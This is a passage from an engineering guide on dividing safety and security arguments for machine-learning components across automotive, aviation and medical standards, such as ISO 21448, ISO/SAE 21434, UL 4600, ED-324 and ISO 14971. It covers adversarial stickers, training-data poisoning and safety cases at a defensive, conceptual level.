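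For a severe impact, the risk value in the standard's example matrix rises from 2 to 5, although the car hasn't changed. The totals are only a rough guide. Breier and Hou cite earlier research concluding that a single value can't express the effort of attacking ML models in automated driving.

The carmaker's choice of method can also determine whether anyone works on a weakness. Breier and Hou found that two of the standard's three example methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. With the points method, the same electromagnetic pulse attack could get any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and what others had already published. For a major impact, one step below severe, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4. ISO/SAE allows companies to skip the clauses on product development and validation for threats with a risk value of 1.

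ISO/SAE 21434 also has cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous the security work must be. They look like ASILs but aren't interchangeable. In the standard's example, an attack that needs physical access gets CAL2 at most, even if the component is rated ASIL D. A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops these levels further and adds a target for how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place. It was still awaiting publication in October 2026.

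### One sticker, two arguments

A haulage company's advert that happens to look like a pedestrian to the network is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but the same image is an attack under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone designed it to make cars brake.

A security team can easily overlook this attack. Many protections check that data come from the camera and that nobody has altered them on the way. The sticker passes both checks because the image is a true picture of the lorry. If the asset list contains only "camera signal", the team will find nothing wrong, so the list should also include the correct detection of pedestrians.

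A radar can help in both cases by showing that the supposed pedestrian is moving at the speed of the lorry, so the car isn't about to hit anyone. UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated sensor data. The example car has only a camera, so it would need new hardware.

The two arguments still need different evidence. Suppose one pattern in 10,000 fools the network. The safety team might show that such patterns hardly ever appear on real lorries. But an attacker with a copy of the network can try 100,000 patterns on a computer, expect to find about ten that work, and print the best one. The security team therefore has to search for the worst pattern it can find and state how much effort the search took.

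Some security measures create new hazards. If a car switches off emergency braking whenever an image looks manipulated, an attacker can disable that braking with any suspicious pattern, and wet snow on the windscreen might do the same. The safety team should review such a measure before anyone builds it.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the network before it reaches the car. Suppose a training set contains two million labelled pedestrians, and somebody deletes the labels of 200 people with yellow umbrellas. The network may learn to ignore pedestrians with yellow umbrellas. One label in 10,000 is missing, which could easily meet a limit on label errors. A random check of 5,000 pedestrians has only a 39% chance of including any of the 200, and a reviewer who found one would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

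The dataset requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, especially traceability, remain useful, but a limit on the average error rate is the wrong test for label errors that someone has deliberately concentrated in one place. The security argument has to cover who can change the labels and how the company would notice a change.

ISO/SAE 21434 is the best standard to assign this attack to, though the fit is imperfect. Training data are normally stored on servers outside the vehicle, which companies can consider but which are outside the standard's scope. However, the standard does require companies to manage tools that can affect a component's cybersecurity, and these arguably include the training software.

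Two newer documents deal with poisoning by name:

- **ISO/IEC 27090** has been an International Standard since 14 October 2026. It covers security threats specific to AI, for any organisation that develops or uses it. According to ISO/IEC (2026), it aims to provide information about the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide from a security company, counts at least a dozen attacks with about a page of advice on each, and notes that the standard largely disregards accidental causes such as design flaws.
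- **prEN 18282** is a draft that went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. It supports the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. The draft covers poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. It has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria, but leaves conventional IT security to other standards and doesn't replace data-governance requirements.

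ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance, while prEN 18282 will set requirements for resisting attacks. Neither sets requirements for physical safety, such as how often a car may fail to detect a pedestrian. The AI Act doesn't apply its high-risk duties directly to cars, so a carmaker would use prEN 18282 mainly as a source of methods.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example doesn't include intent. It covers any input with a small disturbance that makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way, so an advert that does this by accident could qualify. A team that sorts causes by this term alone might send accidents to the security department.

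### Driver monitoring and handover

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the analysis of foreseeable misuse, direct and indirect. Clause 8, on design changes, has separate subclauses on addressing that misuse and on handing over authority. Driver monitoring and handover belong in the misuse part of the argument. ISO 21448 is a general framework for very different functions, so the carmaker has to choose the monitor and decide how much warning a driver needs.

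In the braking car, the driver is always driving, so no handover is needed. The main misuse is relying on the system too much, and a camera that detects when the driver looks away could trigger an earlier warning. A hands-off motorway function also has to hand control back to the driver. If a driver takes eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 120 km/h travels 267 metres in that time. If the car can recognise an obstacle only 150 metres ahead, the driver has 4.5 seconds, which is too little time for a handover, so the car has to brake by itself.

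The monitor also needs its own entries in the hazard list, for example for closed eyes that it can't see behind sunglasses.

Human-factors standards cover how to design the warning and measure people's reactions to it. ISO 15008 covers the legibility of displays in vehicles, and ISO/TR 21959 covers human performance in automated driving. These documents can help a team establish, for instance, that 95% of drivers take over within eight seconds. The ISO 21448 argument still has to address whether the carmaker can accept the risk from the other 5%.

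### Recording a shared cause

ISO/SAE requires companies to set up communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines, and gives the exchange of threat scenarios and hazards as an example. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a method in which security experts pick out the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety, then check them with safety experts against the events in the hazard analysis. This should catch entries that one team has missed, but separate lists can become inconsistent again afterwards.

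A simple rule prevents that: if the same event could happen by chance or on purpose, keep one entry in the hazard list, attach a safety argument and a security argument to it, and close it only when both teams have accepted their own. For the sticker, the entry might look like this:

| | Safety argument | Security argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An advert happens to look like a pedestrian | Someone designs a sticker to make cars brake |
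| Owning standard | ISO 21448, supported by ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Rating | Remaining risk against the acceptance criterion | Severe impact, high feasibility, risk value 5 |
| Evidence | Rate of unneeded braking in normal traffic | Search for the worst pattern, with the effort stated |
| Shared measure | Comparison with a radar | Comparison with a radar |
| Reopen the entry if | The network or the radar changes | The network or the radar changes, or someone publishes a new attack |

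Each argument needs a named person responsible for it. If a later model drops the radar to save money, both people have to explain what replaces it.

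## Assemble the argument for the whole vehicle: UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and the UN rules on automated driving

A carmaker can have a sound safety argument for every cause of harm and still build a dangerous car. Suppose it reuses the pedestrian detector from the emergency braking system in a driverless taxi. The taxi drives in town at up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lights, and has a lidar as well as the camera. (The figures for the taxi are invented.)

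In the ordinary car, a detector that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 led to only one failure in 10 million hours, because the driver braked for nearly everyone. The taxi uses the same detector, and the detector's test results are still correct, but the safety argument relied on a driver and the taxi has none. Its automated driving system has to brake for a pedestrian about once every two hours, so with the same failure rate per pedestrian, it would fail once in 2,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would fail to brake in time for five people a day. To keep to one failure in 10 million hours, the taxi may fail for only one pedestrian in 5 million.

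The lidar helps less than multiplying the two sensors' miss rates suggests, because heavy rain degrades both. If the camera's network misses one pedestrian in 2,000 and the lidar independently misses one in 2,500, both miss the same person one time in 5 million. But if rain makes them both miss one pedestrian in 100,000, that is 50 times the taxi's limit.

Teams can also rely on each other's work without knowing it. The ISO 26262 team might argue that a broken lidar is tolerable because the taxi can finish its trip using the camera. The ISO 21448 team might argue that low sun is tolerable because the lidar still works when the sun blinds the camera. Suppose the lidar breaks once in 10,000 hours, the sun blinds the camera 1% of the time, and the taxi drives on for half an hour after the fault. The taxi will then miss a pedestrian about once in 4 million hours, which is two and a half times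 the limit. Stopping within ten seconds of the fault would reduce this to about once in 720 million hours, but neither team had a reason to require it.

Even if causes never interacted, their risks would add up. If five teams each show that their cause leads to at most one failure in 10 million hours, the taxi may still fail five times as often. Somebody has to set a limit for the whole vehicle, divide it among the causes and check the assumptions that teams take from one another.

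### How to write down a safety case

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the general standard for assurance cases, whether they concern safety or another property. An auditor should be able to check the case, but the standard doesn't prescribe a notation. Many companies use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram. In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller claims support it, and a "solution" points to evidence. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has argued for yet.

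Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give an example for automated trucks. In simplified form, it reads:

- **Goal:** the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.
- **Context:** these conditions include motorways and slip roads, but not heavy snowfall.
- **Strategy:** argue that the truck notices when it leaves these conditions and responds.
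- **Smaller goals:** the truck correctly determines the road type and the snowfall, recognises that it has left its conditions, and then carries out a manoeuvre to stop safely.
- **Solutions:** evidence for each smaller goal.

The starting template lacks the last of the smaller goals. A truck could satisfy the template by detecting the snow and classifying it correctly, even if it then drove on. Such gaps are easier to find when each step is a separate claim than when the steps are spread through a 200-page report.

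A well-drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. The paper builds on a newer method, Assurance 2.0, in which developers also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. For example, "the sun may be low when the lidar breaks" is a defeater for the claim that the taxi can finish its trip using the camera. The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

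### The top of the taxi's argument

The top claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk to anyone while it drives itself in its stated conditions. Below it, each cause gets a branch:

| Branch | Claim | Owning standard | What the branch assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | Faults in the sensors, computers, brakes and code rarely lead to harm | ISO 26262 | After a fault, the remaining sensors can cope with the light and weather |
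| Functional insufficiencies | The taxi copes with low sun, rain and unusual scenes when nothing is broken | ISO 21448 | Both sensors work |
| Learned component | The detector breaks its guarantee in at most one approach in 2,000 | ISO/PAS 8800 | At least 30% of the pedestrian is visible, so the taxi has to slow down beside parked vans |
| Attacks | Nobody can easily make the taxi ignore people or brake without need | ISO/SAE 21434 | The safety team has told the security team which functions matter |
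| Foreseeable misuse | Passengers' predictable mistakes don't lead to harm | ISO 21448 | The taxi operator gives passengers clear instructions |
| Whole vehicle | The assumptions hold together, and the total risk is acceptable | ISO/TS 5083 | The limit reflects what society accepts |

The last column matters most at this level. Each assumption in it needs a matching claim in another branch, or a named person outside the engineering team who ensures it holds. For example, the 30% in the third row becomes a requirement on the software that chooses the taxi's speed.

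The team can't assign the attack branch a share of the numerical limit, because nobody can predict how often attackers will strike. The team has to argue that branch separately and show the result next to the total, rather than entering zero for it.

The last row is debatable. ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of the whole automated driving system and sets requirements for choosing risk criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to it for vehicle-level work. But a company could reasonably choose UL 4600 instead, particularly for a vehicle that ISO/TS 5083 doesn't cover, such as a driverless mining truck.

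A different way of dividing the case comes from Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*. This team from TU Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD derived ten requirements for the structure of such arguments, eight from the literature and two from their own experience. Their structure has four main parts:

- The product argument shows that the vehicle itself meets its risk criteria.
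- The process argument shows that the organisation is capable of building a safe vehicle. It covers safety culture, conformance with standards and compliance with laws.
- The context argument explains the vehicle, its operating conditions and the company's terms to outsiders.
- The soundness argument explains how the team looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning, for example through independent reviews.

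The branches by cause fit inside the product argument, while a certificate for ISO 26262 belongs in the process argument. Keeping the two arguments separate stops a company from using proof that it followed a standard as proof that the taxi detects pedestrians. Loba and colleagues also want each company to justify its choice of standards, because automated vehicles have no agreed list. A table matching each cause to the standard that covers it is a good start on that justification.

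They applied the structure in a project on automated trucks but didn't test whether it helps assessors find more mistakes than other structures do. They accept that the structure of an argument is always partly subjective. Their ten requirements work well as a checklist, but a case can meet them all and still rest on poor evidence.

### Who has to convince whom

| Document | Who has to convince whom | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
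|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer has to convince an independent assessor, who may work for the same company | A safety case that addresses a prescribed set of topics | The acceptable level of risk and the details of security |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Nobody outside the company, unless a contract or law requires it | Risk criteria, safe design, validation and monitoring in use | The value of the risk limit |
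| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer has to convince an approval authority | An audited safety management system, a safety case, testing and in-service reporting | How to measure the human driver who serves as the benchmark |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | It depends on each country's law | The same technical requirements | Whether and how each country adopts it |

UL 4600 covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, from cars to farm machines and light drones. According to UL, the standard doesn't set pass/fail criteria for safety or resolve ethical questions about release. Companies can use ISO 26262 and similar standards to meet it, but they don't have to.

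The independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team judge its technical content, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor to the standard last updated in 2021. The assessor's report states how far the company met the requirements, without revealing the case itself. A city that receives only this report learns that the developers addressed the right topics, but not how often they expect the taxi to hit someone.

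ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers level 3 and level 4 systems. A level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when it asks. A level 4 system, such as the taxi's, needs no such person within its operating conditions. The first sentence of the scope clause mentions only "guidance", which is misleading because the main clauses contain requirements. The document has no normative references, so following it doesn't commit a company to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

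ISO/TS 5083 also covers matters outside the engineering team, such as user training, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. If the safety argument for a robotaxi assumes that somebody cleans the lidar every morning, the operator has to know that. Systems that were already in development when ISO published the document in April 2025 are exempt, and ISO marked it for revision that December.

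*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats the two standards as complementary. UL 4600 provides a claim-based safety case covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. ISO/TS 5083 adds design principles, risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring. For the taxi, the team could use ISO/TS 5083 to guide the work and UL 4600 to check the case for missing topics. This division is sensible, but the company still has to choose the risk limit. The combination also doesn't cover level 5, where a system can drive anywhere, because ISO/TS 5083 stops at level 4.

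The UN rules on automated driving don't cover driver assistance, so the emergency braking car stays under Regulation No. 152. The taxi's manufacturer needs a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) says the duties also extend to suppliers and software developers. The rules also assume that the software doesn't learn while it drives.

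The rules give an authority few fixed thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology with endless possible situations, but the result depends heavily on how well the authority's staff can challenge an argument.

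A guidance document should help them, but it was still a draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a standard mentioned only there remains voluntary.

### When the UN rules take effect

WP.29 adopted both instruments on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 Agreement, including EU members and Japan, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

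| Instrument | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Binding on countries that apply it |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established by the vote on 24 June 2026 | None on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law |
| China's standard GB 44721:2026 | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all types | Mandatory in China |

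News reports disagree about these dates. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, gave late 2026 or early 2027. The best source for Regulation No. 185 is the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July. They have six months to object, after which the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, have objected. That is unlikely, because The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported a unanimous vote. In early December 2026, the regulation is therefore still legally a draft. A country can also accept it but delay applying it.

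The Global Technical Regulation follows a different procedure. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that the vote itself establishes the regulation, whereas Sandhu and colleagues expected it to take effect about a month after a formal notification. After the vote, each country starts its own process and may decide not to adopt the rules. China moved fastest, publishing its mandatory standard on 30 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules build on the UN text and add more detail, so a taxi that satisfies the UN text may need further work for China.

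The UN text will change as well. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (the request for its mandate is on GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer should record which version its safety case addresses.

### How much total risk is acceptable?

"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the usual definition of safety for automated vehicles, but an engineer can't tell from it when to stop improving the taxi. One popular answer is a positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers would. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over some distance and the taxis would kill 60. Supporters can point out that delaying the taxis until they are nearly perfect would mean 40 more deaths over every such distance driven in the meantime.

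A lower total number of deaths can hide a worse outcome for some people. The 100 deaths might be 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians, while the 60 deaths might be 15 occupants and 45 pedestrians. The balance is positive, but 50% more pedestrians would die, and most of them never chose to use a taxi. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds it unclear how companies can address concerns beyond net accident statistics under the existing EU rules and an earlier UN regulation.

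Supporters can reply that the balance should be kept, with extra conditions. Loba and colleagues follow ISO 21448 in pairing an overall criterion with criteria for individual scenarios. The manufacturer could also require that no group of road users be worse off than before. This requirement answers the objection in principle, but showing that it is met takes more evidence, because each group has fewer collisions to count.

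The choice of human drivers for comparison can also change the conclusion. If drunk and exhausted drivers cover little of the distance but cause half of the 100 deaths, alert and sober drivers would kill only about 50 people over the same distance. The taxis' 60 deaths would then be too many. The UN rules use this stricter kind of benchmark, requiring the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

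There is no agreed way to measure such a driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which experts record their opinions of people's driving, but finds that it would have to be scaled up significantly to cover Europe's many driving situations and cultures. A proposed text for the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose their own approach and explain it, without presuming that any approach is better. Two makers of automated taxis could then win approval against different benchmarks. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a motorway truck and a town taxi need different comparisons, but authorities should at least publish the benchmarks they accept.

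The comparison also has to cover the same kinds of roads the taxi uses. National crash statistics include country roads and motorways, where the taxi never drives, so a low-speed taxi that only matches the national average could be much worse than the drivers it replaces. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's rules on automated driving tie the criteria to the system's operating conditions, whereas UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, doesn't.

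Some criteria in ISO 21448 avoid the comparison with human drivers, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that each needs different data. One criterion is to reduce risk until further measures cost too much. This requires an assessment of those measures and lets a company do more when sensors become cheaper, but it gives the public no figure to check. Another is to match an established system with a known safety record, but few driverless taxi systems have such a record because they are too new.

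Acceptable harm also depends on what people want from the taxi. At 20 km/h it would kill fewer people than at 50 km/h but be much less useful. Loba and colleagues therefore treat choosing a speed as a trade-off between physical safety and mobility. Engineers can calculate the consequences of each speed, but they have no special authority to decide how many injuries a faster journey is worth.

For the taxi, the manufacturer could most defensibly combine a positive risk balance against alert, sober drivers on the same kinds of road with limits on the risk to pedestrians and the risk in each known dangerous scenario. The safety case should name the person who approved these limits, because neither UL 4600 nor ISO/TS 5083 provides the numbers.

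### Check the argument on the road

A positive risk balance is only a prediction at release. Even 1,000 taxis driving ten hours a day would need eight years to collect the 30 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. Counting collisions after release is also slow, because at exactly the permitted rate the fleet would fail to brake for a pedestrian only once every 2.7 years.

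Safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds, give earlier warnings. The taxi could count the pedestrians that the lidar tracks but the camera's network misses. The fleet brakes for about 35,000 pedestrians a week, so a network that just meets its limit of one failure in 2,000 would fail 17 or 18 times a week. A weekly count of 35 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the manufacturer would know within a week that something had changed. This count leaves out people whom both sensors miss, so the company also needs reports of collisions, near misses and sudden swerves.

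The UN rules require some of this information. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the intended conditions. Several of these can happen without injuring anyone, so they are useful as early warnings.

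Loba and colleagues describe a life cycle for the argument that includes monitoring. The team starts from a general template, adapts it to the vehicle during development, and keeps updating it after release. When an indicator exceeds its threshold, the team looks for the cause. It may need to change the vehicle, restrict where the vehicle drives or add a missing claim to the argument. It may also find that the threshold was based on a wrong assumption and adjust the threshold.

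Adjusting a threshold is sometimes correct, especially in the first months, when nobody has much data. But it is also the easiest way to make a warning disappear. If the count of missed pedestrians stays at 35 a week, the developers shouldn't be able to raise the threshold to 40 without approval from someone outside the team. That person should first ask how the change affects the limit for the whole taxi.

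## Adapt the division to aircraft, medical devices and machinery

The five questions for sorting a car's hazards also work for other products, but the answers lead to different documents. Aviation divides the work by level of design, from the whole aircraft down to a single program or chip. Medical device makers record every cause of harm in one risk file. Machine builders assess risk separately from the reliability of the controls that reduce it. None of these sectors has a full counterpart to ISO 21448, so they differ most from the car industry in how they treat a system that is dangerous even though nothing in it has failed.

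| Sector | Document | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ARP4754B (ED-79B) | 2023 | Development of aircraft and their systems |
| Aviation | ARP4761A (ED-135) | 2023 | Methods of safety assessment |
| Aviation | DO-178C (ED-12C) | 2011 | Software |
| Aviation | DO-254 (ED-80) | 2000 | Electronic hardware |
| Medicine | ISO 14971 | 2019 | Risk management |
| Medicine | IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | Software life cycle |
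| Medicine | ISO/TS 24971-2 | 2026 | Guidance on machine learning risks |
| Machinery | ISO 12100 | 2010 | Risk assessment and risk reduction |
| Machinery | ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | Reliability of safety-related controls |
| Machinery | ISO/TR 22100-5 | 2021 | Machine learning in the risk assessment |
| Machinery | ISO 10218-1 and -2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their applications |

The aviation documents have two numbers because American and European bodies publish the same text. Committees have been working on new editions of ISO 12100 and IEC 62304, so anyone who needs clause numbers should check for a newer edition first.

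### Aviation: one process, several levels

Aircraft developers start with a functional hazard assessment, which rates how severe the effects would be if a function stopped working or worked incorrectly. The rating sets a development assurance level (DAL). A catastrophic effect gives DAL A, a hazardous one B, a major one C and a minor one D. DALs resemble ASILs, but they normally depend on severity alone, so they aren't lowered when the hazardous situation is rare.

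ARP4754B covers this work for the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A supplies the methods, such as fault trees. Engineers then pass requirements and a development assurance level (DAL) down to each component. DO-178C covers the software and DO-254 the complex electronics.

Aviation has no separate standard for inadequate specifications. ARP4754B requires engineers to validate their requirements by showing they are correct and complete. A specification that omits wet runways contains a development error, which the ordinary development process is supposed to catch.

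The DO-178C process depends heavily on tracing. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, to show that they implemented every requirement. They also trace code back to requirements, because code without a matching requirement may do something nobody wanted.

Neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can identify which weights detect a runway with worn markings, or which requirement a particular weight implements. Code coverage is no more help than it is in a car. Moving the network to the aircraft creates another problem, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers train the network on powerful computers, but it flies on limited avionics hardware, and small differences between the two can change its outputs. Test results from the training computer may therefore not apply to the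 version on board.

### What ED-324 would take over

ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, would add a layer between ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. System engineers set the constituent's requirements, and its developers manage the data, train the model and verify it. Programmers and hardware engineers then implement the trained model under DO-178C or DO-254, which stay unchanged.

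Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the last check has to happen after integration, because tests of separate software and hardware items can't show that the implemented model still performs like the trained one.

ED-324 would thus own much of what ISO/PAS 8800 covers in cars, but the first issue has narrow limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American regulator based on the seventh draft, lists these:

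- It covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service.
- It stops at DAL C. If the hazard assessment gives A or B, developers can't use it.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

The presentation describes a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This description can fit a network that is expected to make mistakes if the requirements permit some errors, as they did for the pedestrian detector. The system engineers then have to make sure that the aircraft can tolerate those errors.

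ED-324 is still a draft. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and lists another working group meeting on 7 December. The date could easily slip again. Companion reports on human factors and information security have the same target, and those on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow by mid-2027.

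Even after publication, ED-324 will be a route to approval only if the European and American authorities formally accept it as a way to show compliance, as they have with DO-178C.

### How EASA and the FAA fill the interval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, publishing the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024. The paper sets numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. One objective is to put a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but only for models that are "frozen" at approval. EASA doesn't present the objectives as a definitive way to comply. It applies them to individual projects through special conditions, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues it will at first reject machine learning constituents that contain DAL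 A or B items.

EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. Consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026.

Binding rules are further off. EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It sets general specifications for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal has to connect to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had still not responded to the comments on the first proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and won't allow certified systems to learn in service.

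The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications, agreeing with each applicant in an "issue paper" on how the project will show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the network was a cautious choice and was rated Design Assurance Level (DAL) D. Collins documented the network's operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements even though the network was only a small part of the software.

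A runway detector can't reuse that agreement unchanged, and the FAA doesn't seem close to issuing general policy. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the model deployed on the aircraft. The FAA wants evidence about that model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

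The objection is sound, since a careful process can still produce a network that misses runways. But the measurements, like SMIRK's miss rate, depend on process records showing that test images stayed out of the training set. An applicant who wants approval on both sides of the Atlantic should plan to produce both measurements and process evidence.

Evidence from service is the least developed part. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes that developers and operators create themselves.

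### A camera that finds the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical case. The FAA sponsored the research but doesn't treat it as policy. After touchdown, three cameras photograph the runway. Each feeds a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three estimates, and the autopilot steers.

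The hazard assessment rates both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, so the system is DAL A. Further down, the same assessment lists two failure conditions of the network:

- **Robustness failure:** noise or distortion in the image leads the network to a wrong estimate.
- **Out-of-distribution input:** the image is too unlike the training data, so a filter rejects it and the network produces no estimate.

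A carmaker would put the wrong estimate under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and a failed camera under ISO 26262. Here, one assessment covers both failures. Paul and colleagues count a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even though the network may be performing as well as expected.

Keeping them together shows that a stricter filter trades wrong estimates for missing ones. In the car with emergency braking, a missing detection at least leaves an attentive driver in control. In this aircraft, losing all three estimates is as catastrophic as acting on wrong ones, so the developers can't make the system safe simply by rejecting more images.

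The design also requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This works if the networks make different mistakes. If they were trained on the same images, a long strip of fresh tar might cause the same error in all three, and the system would not announce a failure because the estimates would agree. The requirement doesn't state how long a cycle lasts. If it lasted one second, the interval at which the training images were recorded, an aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second would cover 400 metres before the announcement.

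The team used a public research network trained on about 180,000 simulated images of a single runway. Its error score at night was roughly four to six times its score in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. The score combines errors in position and angle, so it doesn't measure how often the aircraft would leave the runway. The test images also show the runway used in training.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a better test for a related system that locates the runway during the approach. It divides the data by runway, so the detector is tested on runways that were not in its training data. However, the stated conditions cover only clear daylight, distinctive markings, and one fully visible runway in the approach path.

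At DAL A, the alignment system is beyond the limits of both ED-324 and EASA's initial policy. Paul and colleagues therefore tested an alternative argument based on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards can't handle:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
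- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Developers show innocuity instead of tracing code back to requirements, since nobody can trace the weights. They list the ways the network could contribute to harm, then show that each one is covered by a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output.

This is a reasonable substitute, but it depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove for a real-world system. Until an authority accepts this kind of argument at DAL A, a developer would do better to give the network a less critical job, such as advising a pilot who is already steering by other means.

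### Medicine: one risk file for every cause

ISO 14971 requires a medical device manufacturer to look for hazards both in normal use and after a fault, and to consider foreseeable misuse. It covers risks from data security and usability as well as from radiation and electricity. The risk argument for a medical device therefore belongs under ISO 14971, whatever the answers to the five questions.

The manufacturer describes how each hazard could lead to harm, estimates the risk and compares it with criteria it set in advance. It then reduces the risk where necessary, judges the total remaining risk, and keeps collecting information after the device is sold. All the records go into a risk management file. Like ISO 21448, the standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

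IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, including planning, testing, maintenance and the handling of reported problems. It sorts software into three classes: A if a failure can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and C if it could cause death or serious injury. Because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a programming error, manufacturers assume that the software will fail and assess the consequences. Following IEC 62304 gives them good evidence for the risk file about how the software was built, but the standard doesn't cover how many bleeds a neural network may miss.

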